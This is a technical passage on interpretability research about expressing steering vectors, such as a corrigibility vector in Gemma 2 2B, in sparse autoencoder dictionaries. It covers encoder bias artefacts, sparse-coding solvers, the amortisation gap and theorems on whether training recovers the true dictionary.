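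On activations, this encoder works perfectly well. An activation with two units of agreement, (2, 0, −5), gets the code (2, 0, 0, 0), and one with a unit of complaint, (0, 1, −5), gets (0, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives the steering vector

v = (2, −1, 0) = 2d₁ − d₂

This vector has an exact two-atom code, but the encoder maps it to (2, 0, 3.8, 5), and maps the zero vector to (0, 0, 3, 5). In both cases the top two latents are d₄ and chess, and most of their size comes from the bias. The bias compensates for a default component that the subtraction has already removed.

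Making v longer doesn't restore the default component. If we scale v to 5, about the length of an activation, the code becomes (4.5, 0, 4.8, 5.0), and d₄ and chess still have the largest coefficients.

Without the bias, the code for v is (2, 0, 0.8, 0). The agreement coefficient is now correct. Complaint is missing because its correct coefficient, −1, is negative, and chess appears only because its atom has a cosine of −0.8 with the complaint atom. The relative error is only 0.27, so a reader could easily conclude from this code that v makes the model talk about chess.

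### The corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B

Mayne and colleagues demonstrated these problems for steering vectors in a real model. They took their corrigibility vector from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the layer where steering worked best, and passed it through an SAE with 16,384 latents, of which about 173 fire on a typical activation. Then they did the same with a vector of zeros. These were the five most active latents for the corrigibility vector:

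| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The steering vector is much shorter than any activation at that layer, so the encoder's bias outweighs the vector's inner products with the encoder's rows. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for six other behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Latents 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second every time.

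Latent 4888 behaves like d₄ in the example. Activations on random text are strongly negative along its direction, and the encoder offsets this with a large positive bias. The subtraction that produces a steering vector removes this default component, and rescaling the vector to the length of an activation doesn't restore it.

A non-negative code also can't represent a latent firing less strongly when the behaviour is present. Of the latents that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired less strongly on the prompts with the behaviour. Even among the 100 latents whose mean activation changed most, between 44 and 58 fired less strongly with the behaviour, depending on which behaviour was tested.

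This happens with latents 14004 and 3517, whose atoms have a cosine of −0.82. Latent 14004 fires strongly on prompts without corrigibility and not on those with it, so its coefficient in the steering vector should be negative, but the encoder gives it zero. Latent 3517 rarely fires on either kind of prompt. Like chess in the example, it fires on the steering vector only because its atom is nearly opposite to 14004's.

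Mayne and colleagues also raise the possibility that neither reading is right for every activation. Adding the vector where feature 14004 is active would weaken that feature, while adding it where 14004 is inactive might strengthen feature 3517 instead. We can't distinguish these cases from the vector alone, so its interpretation may depend on the activations we add it to.

One limitation is that the SAE was trained on the base model, while the vector came from the instruction-tuned model. The mismatch could affect which latents are relevant, but it doesn't explain why the zero vector gets nearly the same code. The tests show that the encoder's decomposition is misleading, but they don't show whether a good one exists in the dictionary.

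### Solvers on the same example

At each step, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the remainder (the part the code doesn't yet account for) and then refits all the coefficients by least squares. For v, the inner products with the four atoms are 2, −1, 0.8 and 0, so OMP picks d₁ with a coefficient of 2. The remainder is (0, −1, 0). OMP then picks d₂, which has the largest absolute inner product with this remainder, and gives it a coefficient of −1, which reduces the remainder to zero.

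If we forbid negative coefficients, as the SAE does, OMP has to pick d₃ at the second step and ends with 2d₁ + 0.8d₃, the same code that the encoder produces without its bias. No other solver could do better, because this is the best non-negative fit that the four atoms allow.

OMP can also make mistakes of its own. Add a fifth atom:

d₅ = (0.8, −0.48, 0.36)

OMP picks d₅ first because its inner product with v is 2.08, slightly more than d₁'s. It then picks d₄, which cancels the unwanted third coordinate. Neither atom belongs to the exact two-atom code, but together they leave a relative error of only 0.08. OMP never removes an atom it has picked, so it needs a third to fit v exactly.

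Gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies introduced in 2008, is similar to OMP but requires less computation. It picks atoms by the same rule, then moves the coefficients one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, whereas OMP refits them all exactly. Here it makes the same first two choices as OMP, with a larger error. At the third step it picks d₁ where OMP picks d₂, because its different coefficients leave a different remainder.

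ℓ₁ minimisation doesn't commit to one atom at a time. The sum of absolute values that it minimises is 3 for 2d₁ − d₂ and 3.6 for OMP's three-atom code, and no other exact code has a sum as low as 3, so it finds the right answer. In practice v is rarely an exact combination of a few atoms, and researchers usually minimise

½‖v − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where a larger λ gives a sparser code. With λ = 0.1, both correct coefficients shrink and a little of d₅ appears. The results for the five-atom dictionary, with negative coefficients allowed, are:

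| Method | Code for v | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| OMP, two atoms | 2.39d₅ − 0.86d₄ | 0.08 |
| OMP, three atoms | 2.5d₅ − 0.9d₄ + 0.2d₂ | 0 |
| Gradient pursuit, two atoms | 2.08d₅ − 0.75d₄ | 0.15 |
| ℓ₁ minimisation, exact fit | 2d₁ − d₂ | 0 |
| ℓ₁ minimisation, λ = 0.1 | 1.73d₁ − 0.80d₂ + 0.22d₅ | 0.07 |

The ℓ₁ method isn't always better. For the seventeen-atom dictionary above, it returned nine atoms when eight were enough. Tropp's condition on the Babel function would guarantee that both methods succeed, but trained dictionaries with close pairs of atoms don't meet it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives structural assumptions that ensure a dictionary meets this condition.

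A popular algorithm for the version with λ is FISTA, a faster variant of ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). ISTA starts from a code of zeros and repeats the update

c ← shrink(c + ηDᵀ(v − Dc))

where η is a step size and "shrink" moves every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. In the first update c is zero, so the algorithm takes the inner product of v with each atom and applies a threshold, much as a one-pass encoder does. In later updates it uses the remainder v − Dc, so an atom loses weight if others already account for its share of v. A one-pass encoder has no way to make this correction.

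SAEs use encoders because they are fast, which matters when processing billions of activations. A researcher with only one steering vector can use a slower method. Comparing the vector with every atom in the common Gemma dictionary takes about 38 million multiplications. Fifty steps of OMP require fifty such comparisons plus some small least-squares fits, which a laptop can finish in about a second.

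### What researchers have tried

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations first and subtracting afterwards. The encoder then receives only activations, and the difference of two non-negative codes can have negative entries. In the four-atom example, this gives (2, −1, 0, 0), the code we want. They leave testing the method to future work and warn that it includes the SAE's error twice, once for each prompt in a pair.

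The encoder's errors on activations also carry over into the difference of codes. If we add d₅ to the example and set its encoder weights by the same rule, the encoder also assigns 1.6 units of d₅ to the activation with two units of agreement, because d₅ overlaps with d₁. The difference then contains 1.6 units of an atom that isn't needed to write v. Training can reduce such errors by adjusting the encoder's weights, but it can't eliminate them all.

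A signed activation rule, such as the AbsTopK rule described earlier, allows negative coefficients. Applied to v without the encoder's bias, it keeps 2 and −1, which is the right code in the four-atom dictionary. With the bias, the largest entries are still those of d₄ and chess, so signed rules don't make it safe to pass a steering vector through an encoder.

The SAE in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* is trained on steering vectors. It has no decoder bias and doesn't centre the data, so every reconstruction is purely a combination of atoms. But the coefficients are non-negative, so a steering vector and its opposite need different atoms.

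Several groups have kept an existing dictionary and replaced the encoder with a solver. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes passing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL through an SAE's encoder. A single anger latent steered better than the original anger vector, but results for a wedding vector were mixed. A separate section suggests replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit. On activations, gradient pursuit beat taking the encoder's top latents and refitting their coefficients, so it must have chosen better latents as well as better coefficients.

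Gradient pursuit doesn't always work. In *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* (Kharlapenko et al., 2024), the unmodified algorithm failed on task vectors. A task vector is extracted from a model as it infers a task from examples in its prompt, and adding the vector to the activations makes the model perform the task without the examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues instead started from the encoder's code and improved it by gradient descent. A later paper, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025), reports that a sparse sum of latents approximates task vectors well. Starting from the encoder's code is a reasonable compromise, though gradient descent may not recover a latent that the encoder missed because of its bias.

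Two latents can reconstruct a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, and gradient pursuit, FISTA and the difference of mean codes all select the same two. This agreement is much better evidence than a good fit from one solver, because the methods fail in different ways. Such agreement is harder to get for a longer expansion. For sycophancy vectors in Gemma models, the same approach found no sparse combination that reproduced the steering.

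Rajaram and colleagues used a different kind of solver for the image-class vectors described earlier. They gave every atom a coefficient and a random gate that can close completely, then optimised them all together by gradient descent. The objective rewards a high cosine with the target and penalises the expected number of open gates. Like ℓ₁ minimisation, this method optimises over all the atoms at once, but it penalises the number of atoms used instead of the size of their coefficients. It isn't guaranteed to find the best code, because gradient descent can settle on a poor one.

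*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) applies a solver to 192-atom SAEs for networks that choose actions. The solver, orthogonal least squares, picks the atom that would leave the smallest error *after* refitting, and allows both positive and negative coefficients. According to the paper, success shows only that a few dictionary directions can produce a useful intervention, not that any one of them is a feature with a meaning of its own.

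### How many features a linear pass can read

Even on ordinary activations, a one-pass encoder has a limitation that solvers don't. It estimates each latent's coefficient from a single inner product, so the estimate includes interference from every other active atom that isn't perpendicular to that latent's encoder vector.

As described earlier, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for such a linear reading to work for every combination of k active features out of m. They also prove a lower bound that nearly matches this:

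(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

ℓ₁ minimisation needs only on the order of k log(m/k).

The upper bound is easier to prove. If all cosines between atoms are below ε/k, k active features with strengths of at most 1 can add at most ε to any reading. Random directions need about k² log m dimensions to meet this condition.

The proof of the lower bound starts from the table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. This table has m rows and m columns but a rank of at most d, the number of dimensions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and a theorem of Alon's implies that such a low-rank table must have a large entry off the diagonal. The same holds when the table is restricted to any large subset of the features. Garg and colleagues then draw a graph that links two features whenever one interferes with the other by more than ε/k. Every large group of features contains a link, so by Turán's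 theorem the graph has many links, and some probe responds to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

The result barely changes when the probe has a bias and an activation function, so it also applies to a ReLU encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million features with 100 active. Setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, they find that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading needs about 20,000. For the common Gemma dictionary with 50 active atoms, the same calculation gives about 290 and 3,700. Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions fall between these two figures, although the real constants could easily change this comparison.

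A guarantee for every combination may be more than we need. Vompa fixes one set of k active features, draws the dictionary at random and asks how likely linear reading is to work. On the order of k log m dimensions are then enough. More precisely, if there is no noise and no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ when

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

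With 2,304 dimensions, 16,384 atoms, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the formula covers 19 active atoms. It is conservative, but the practical limit isn't much higher. With fifty atoms active at strength 1, the interference in each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.15. A threshold of 0.5 would find nearly all fifty, along with about six inactive atoms.

So a one-pass encoder works quite well for random directions with equal coefficients, and the k² bound reflects rare, unlucky combinations. Steering vectors may be much harder to encode. Their coefficients can vary widely, and a coefficient of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from interference of 0.15. Their active atoms may also be related in meaning and overlap more than random ones do. Vompa's guarantee doesn't cover a trained dictionary whose overlaps depend on which features occur together.

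The spread of coefficients also affects which solver works best. Vompa trained SAEs with 32 active latents on the language model Qwen3-4B and compared three encoders: one-pass TopK, matching pursuit, and a method that refines a TopK code over several steps, updating all the coefficients at once and keeping the largest. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.100 with TopK and 0.041 with matching pursuit. With the third method, the loss rose by 0.098 after four steps and 0.132 after sixteen, so the extra steps made the result worse. All three encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance, so variance explained is a poor way to choose between them here.

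Vompa attributes the advantage of matching pursuit to a few very large coefficients in the language model's codes. Removing these first makes the smaller ones easier to find. On the image model CLIP, whose coefficients are more even, both multi-step methods did much better than TopK and differed little from each other. A steering vector with a few dominant coefficients should suit OMP too, unless another atom resembles the sum of the terms with the largest coefficients, as d₅ did.

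### The amortisation gap

Training an encoder amortises the search for sparse codes, because one compute-intensive round of training replaces a separate search for every activation. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with the best sparse code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that when there are more atoms than dimensions, a one-pass encoder always has this gap on some codes, even if the dictionary is perfect and a solver could recover every code.

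The proof is short. Let W = ED, so that Wᵢⱼ is the response of latent i to one unit of atom j. When atom j is the only one active, latent j must respond with 1 and every other latent with zero or less, so that ReLU removes it. Now activate atoms i and j together. Latent i must still give exactly 1, so

Wᵢᵢ + Wᵢⱼ = 1

But Wᵢᵢ is already 1, so Wᵢⱼ must be zero. Repeating this for every pair makes W the identity matrix, which has rank m. However, W passes through only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, which is less than m.

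O'Neill and colleagues describe this as a worst-case result. It requires exact coefficients for every possible sparse code, and it doesn't give the size or frequency of the errors. Earlier work proved that one-pass encoders can find the right atoms with high probability for typical codes, provided their weights are close to the true dictionary. The two results don't conflict. For a steering vector, the coefficients matter less than the choice of atoms, because we can refit them afterwards.

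Experiments suggest that the gap can be large enough to matter. O'Neill and colleagues generated 8-dimensional data from codes with three of 16 atoms active, and gave each method the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer recovered the codes nearly 10% better than the usual encoder, measured by the average correlation between true and estimated coefficients. Optimising the SAE's code separately for each input did better still. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a matching-pursuit encoder explained 95% of the variance in synthetic data with about 58 active atoms, while a TopK encoder explained 82% with 60. Both SAEs had recovered the true dictionary about equally well (scores of 0.99 and 0.98), so the difference in fit probably came mostly from the encoders.

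Better codes aren't necessarily easier to interpret. On activations from GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder, and an iterative sparse-coding method. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, and another copy used the explanation to predict where the latent fires. The median score was about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE and the iterative method, and 0.83 for the SAE with the hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they hadn't tuned the iterative method well. More steps don't help every task either. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), tests on Gemma 2 2B showed that accuracy at detecting concepts from one or five latents peaked within the first few steps, while performance on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating an entity's attributes, generally kept improving.

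*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (Fumero, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the error in an SAE's codes. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and on how sparse the codes are, as in the classical theory. The lower bound comes from instability when the SAE repeatedly encodes and decodes. An SAE can therefore have the wrong codes even if its dictionary is correct and its reconstructions are perfect. A training penalty that encourages consistent codes improved recovery on both synthetic and real data.

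There is also strong evidence that encoders aren't always the main problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with combinations of features that hadn't occurred together in training. FISTA with the true dictionary handled these almost perfectly, and a classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate. But when they kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, the codes hardly improved, because many of the atoms pointed in the wrong directions. O'Neill and colleagues saw large gains from optimisation, but their test supplied the correct dictionary, and a solver can't find a short expansion that the dictionary doesn't contain.

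### How to read a failure or a success

A useless decomposition from an encoder is not evidence that the dictionary lacks a short expansion of the steering vector. In the four-atom example, the encoder would rank d₄ and chess first even if v were exactly d₁.

A solver's failure to find a short expansion is better evidence that none exists, but it isn't proof, since OMP missed an exact two-atom code in the five-atom dictionary. A bound can sometimes rule out a short expansion. The share of a unit vector's squared length that any k atoms capture is at most the sum of their squared inner products with it, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix. Suppose the fifty largest squared inner products add up to 0.1. Then fifty atoms can capture more than 20% only if that eigenvalue is below 0.5, so some combination of them partly cancels. The bound is most useful when the atoms are well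 separated, and near-duplicates or near-opposites can make it useless.

A large dictionary can fit even unrelated vectors fairly well, so a solver's results should be compared with controls. One control is to run the same solver, with the same number of atoms and the same rule about signs, on matched random vectors of the kind described earlier. Another is to replace the dictionary with a random one, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that simple baselines match fully trained SAEs on common measures of quality. A fit is informative to the extent that it beats these controls, and more so if solvers that fail in different ways choose the same atoms.

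## Whether training finds the right dictionary

Even a perfect solver can use only the atoms in its dictionary. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests, replacing the encoder hardly helped because many SAE atoms pointed in the wrong directions. They could tell because they had generated the data from a known dictionary. For a real network, nobody knows the true dictionary or whether there is one. Theory can still give conditions for identifiability, which means that the activations determine the dictionary and its codes, up to the order and scale of the atoms.

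### What the classical theorems require

The basic argument is geometric. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of two atoms from a dictionary whose spark is above 4. Activations that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, those that use atoms 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet only along atom 1. Planes with no atom in common meet only at zero, because any other shared vector would have two different two-atom codes. Anyone who can sort the activations into planes can therefore find the atoms along the lines where the planes cross.

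Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved a general version in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* Suppose the dictionary's spark is above 2k, every activation has an exact code with at most k atoms, and the data contain enough different codes on every set of k atoms. Then any dictionary of the same size that also gives every activation an exact code with at most k atoms must match the original up to the order and scale of its atoms, regardless of how it was found.

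SAEs meet few of these conditions. Their reconstructions aren't exact, and researchers choose the number of atoms and the sparsity without knowing the true values. Variety is a problem too. If French text and legal text always occurred together, their activations would fill a single plane, and any two directions in that plane would fit them equally well. Data on every set of fifty atoms from a dictionary of 16,384 would take more than 10¹⁴⁶ activations. (Nelson and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, needs far fewer sets.)

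A uniqueness theorem also doesn't provide a fast way to find the dictionary. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives a fast method for dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. If the columns of X are activations and the columns of C are their codes, then X = DC, where D is the dictionary. Because D is invertible, the rows of X and the rows of C have the same linear combinations. Each row of C lists one atom's coefficients across the data and is mostly zeros. If the codes are random and sparse enough, these rows are the sparsest non-zero combinations, and linear programming can find them. Each code can have at most on the order of √d active atoms, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 2,304, that limit is 48 if the constant is 1.

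This argument fails for an overcomplete dictionary because X then has fewer rows than C. A row of C, which holds one atom's coefficients, is generally not a linear combination of the rows of X, and in that case no linear probe can recover those coefficients exactly.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an SAE that has no biases and whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They assume that features fire independently with non-negative strengths, and that no two features' directions have a positive cosine. They prove that, as each feature's chance of firing approaches zero, the true dictionary is the only optimal one for an SAE with one latent per feature, and the SAE's codes are correct.

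The theorem's limit requires activations that almost never contain more than one feature. Having 50 of 16,384 features active at a time does not meet this condition, even though each feature is silent 99.7% of the time on average. When more than one feature is active, the codes can be wrong. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), which the SAE encodes as (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code gives the second feature a fifth of its true strength and omits the third. No encoder could avoid this, because the two features largely cancelled before the encoder received the activation. The atoms in this example are still correct, so a solver could expand a causal direction in them.

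Wrong atoms are a more serious problem. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find that an SAE with more latents than there are features can reconstruct perfectly without recovering any of them. A small example shows how. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), active one at a time, and give an SAE three latents whose encoder rows and atoms are both

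(0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71)

With ReLU, the first feature gets the code (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the second gets (0.71, 0, 0.71). Both reconstructions are exact, but no atom has a cosine above 0.71 with either feature, so a steering vector for one feature would need two atoms. TopK with K = 1 would exclude this solution, so the choice of sparsity limit can matter as much as the reconstruction error.

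Training can also stop at a poor solution. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, K is 1 and the SAE has two latents for the same two features. The first latent fires for both and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the second never fires. Adjusting the decoder alone doesn't reduce the error, and adjusting the encoder alone doesn't either, unless the change is large enough to alter which features activate which latents. The second latent receives no gradient, so it stays dead. Tang and colleagues prove that solutions like this are common. One remedy is to restart dead latents in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly, which lowered the final loss in their test on Llama 3.1 8B.

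Their theorems apply when at most about one feature is active on average. Their synthetic benchmark is harder, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and about ten active at a time. A TopK SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 85% of the features with a cosine above 0.95. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, and their average best cosines were 0.21 and 0.24, compared with about 0.15 for random directions. However, the benchmark compares features with encoder rows, which are read directions, rather than with the dictionary's atoms, so the atoms may be better than these scores suggest.

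*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a training algorithm, whereas the other papers analyse the loss. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires rarely but doesn't stop firing altogether. The paper proves that this algorithm recovers every feature if the activations are sparse, non-negative sums of nearly perpendicular features and meet some further statistical conditions. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a practical version learned more consistent features across runs than the other methods tested.

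Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumption about where the data come from. The analysis concerns an ideal dictionary with unit-length atoms and non-negative codes, chosen separately for each activation to minimise the average of

‖x − Dc − β′‖² + 2λ‖c‖₁

At an optimum, no small change to the codes can reduce this loss, which restricts which atoms can coexist. Suppose the atoms of latents i and j are at an angle θ, and let μ be the mean of latent j's coefficient cⱼ. Then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of (cⱼ − μ)/μ over the activations on which latent i is off. If the two latents fire independently and each is off more than half the time, these values run from −1 to above 1, so every angle is allowed. If latent j instead stands for Labradors and latent i for dogs, j is off whenever i is off. The only value is then −1, so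 the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate atoms for both, even if the network has a direction for each.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Some pairs violated the condition on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code. A dictionary that is optimal for English web text may therefore be a poor choice for expanding a steering vector made from code prompts.

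When latents are plentiful, the ℓ₁ penalty can also lead training to add atoms that match no feature in the network. In the earlier toy dictionary, writing d₁ + d₂ with the halfway atom d₄ took a smaller sum of coefficients than writing it with d₁ and d₂. Adding such an atom lowers the loss, so training could add it even if the network had no feature for Canada. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, there is an optimum in which every activation has its own atom.

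| Work | What it analyses | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Optimal SAE with tied weights | Independent features, almost never two active | Only the true atoms are optimal |
| Chen and colleagues | One training algorithm | Sparse sums of nearly perpendicular features | The algorithm finds every feature |
| Tang and colleagues | The loss of many SAE designs | About one active feature at most | Wrong atoms can also reach zero loss |
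| Dorrell | Ideal dictionary with an ℓ₁ penalty | None about the source of the data | Some pairs of atoms can't coexist |

### Why a network might have a dictionary to find

None of these results explains why a network's activations would come from a well-behaved sparse dictionary in the first place. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, offer a possible reason for classifiers. In their model, an input has a list z of hidden variables, at most k of them non-zero, and the probabilities of the labels are

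softmax(U\*A\*z)

The matrix A\* compresses z into fewer numbers, and its spark is above 2k. A classifier with enough dimensions, trained to the global minimum of its loss, must reproduce these probabilities. The part of its last layer that affects the output must then be a linear function of z, Az. Zhou and Klindt prove that A has the same null space as A\*. Spark depends only on the null space, so A's spark is also above 2k, and every z has a unique k-atom code in the activations.

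As with the earlier change of inner product, the null-space property carries over, but coherence and restricted isometry might not. The classifier could therefore have exact codes that are unique but very sensitive to noise.

The theorem makes its sparse-recovery assumption about the process that produces the labels instead of about the network, but this may be no easier to justify. It also requires the representation to have at least as many dimensions as the rank of U\*A\*. With fewer, the best representation is generally nonlinear. Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 dimensions to predict the next token from a vocabulary of about 256,000, so it could have far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. The theorem concerns a classifier's last layer, while most SAEs are trained on middle layers.

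In Zhou and Klindt's synthetic experiments, a sparse solver fitted using the true variables recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level they tried. When only one variable was active, dictionary learning without that help reached an average correlation of about 0.86, and it did notably worse when more were active. Training can therefore fail to find the dictionary even when the activations contain everything needed for a unique sparse code.

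### When the size and sparsity aren't known

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares only dictionaries with the same size and the same k. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, allow both to vary. They start from a postulate that every representation equals Az exactly, where A has M unit-length atoms and z has at most K non-zero entries, none of them negative. A must also satisfy

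‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it ensures that no combination of 2K atoms comes close to cancelling. It tolerates more than the classical conditions do. A pair of atoms with a cosine of −0.82, like the one in Gemma 2, rules out the classical stable-recovery theorem, but here it only means that γ can't exceed 0.42.

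Peng and colleagues prove that if the data also contain enough different codes on every set of K atoms, no other dictionary satisfying the lower condition can represent the data exactly with a smaller K. A dictionary that satisfies this condition and represents the data exactly with the same number of atoms and the same K must be the true dictionary. One with fewer atoms must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

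Their informal example is a street where trees usually stand beside sidewalks. Having a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" makes descriptions shorter when both are present. But describing a tree on its own then takes two words, that one and another meaning "no sidewalk", instead of just "tree".

The proof links each true atom to the competing atoms needed to build it. If the competing dictionary always uses fewer than 2K atoms, every group of true atoms is linked to at least as many competing atoms. Hall's marriage theorem then pairs each true atom with a different competing atom, so the competing dictionary can't be smaller than the true one. This argument doesn't rule out a *larger* dictionary with the same K, which could contain the extra atoms for combinations.

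### The recovery principle

Real SAEs probably have far fewer atoms than the network has features. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the m most common. Take any dictionary with m atoms and the correct K whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It approximately recovers every feature for which

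pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) falls, so the guarantee covers a growing list of features, starting with the most common.

The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on every input, that no feature always accompanies another, and that the active coefficients vary freely between 0 and 1. The proof first shows that if a small dictionary accurately reconstructs everything built from one set of K features, then some K of its atoms must span nearly the same subspace. The dictionary might use different atoms for different points in that subspace, but the lower isometry condition prevents the choice of atoms from changing too quickly between nearby points, so a single set of atoms must cover a sizeable region. Intersecting the recovered subspaces then isolates individual features, as with the planes above.

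The guarantee covers few features. Suppose the i-th most common feature has probability proportional to 1/i², and set C to 1. Then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers the √m most common features. That is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms and about 360 for one of 131,072. If the probabilities fall as 1/i, as word frequencies in ordinary text roughly do, the theorem covers no features unless the dictionary is close to full size. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and expect stronger theorems to be possible.

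### Tests on embedding models

The principle predicts that SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, should share their most common features. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and matched each atom with at most one other.

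In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of Gemini's atoms and 69.4% of Nemotron's had a match in every larger dictionary. Chance can't explain this, because the closest of 131,072 random atoms to a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it. Matching latents by the correlation between their activations, instead of by their atoms, gave somewhat lower shares of 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts. The share of atoms that persisted is far larger than the theorem guarantees, so the result supports the general picture more than the specific bound.

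When SAEs with 16,384 atoms were trained on five different selections of the texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it, between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across pairs of selections. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. The SAEs therefore have more in common than the overall shape of the data would explain.

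A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for sparse expansion. If a causal direction coincides with an atom in one dictionary, a matching atom in another may capture only half its squared length, leaving a relative error of 0.71. Expressing the direction in the second dictionary would then take several more atoms.

Peng and colleagues wrote some atoms from small dictionaries as combinations of atoms from the largest one. A Gemini atom from the 4,096-atom dictionary responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. In the 131,072-atom dictionary, it was a combination of five atoms, one for each of these and one for the general idea of change. So a direction can need only one atom in a small dictionary because training has merged several features into that atom, but five in a large dictionary that separates them.

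These results come from models that turn a whole text into one vector. That vector is the model's output, so a direction in it has no later layers to affect. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams, where researchers find most steering vectors, as a natural next test.

### What changes between training runs

Language-model SAEs look less stable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its atom both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia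 layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unshared latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A single training run therefore misses features that another run finds. A steering vector that contrasts such citations with other text might have a one-atom expansion in only one of the two dictionaries.

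The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Peng and colleagues' figure of about 70% comes from matching only the atoms of small dictionaries, which should contain mainly the most common features. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder rows to match too, and they included the rarest latents in large dictionaries. They also found that larger SAEs share a smaller proportion of their latents, which would happen if common features recur across SAEs and the rest do not. Their data on firing frequency only partly support this explanation. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in just one, but many unshared latents fired more often than the average shared one.

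Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. If a steering vector has similar expansions in two of these SAEs, that is weaker evidence that training found the right dictionary than the same agreement between independent runs would be.

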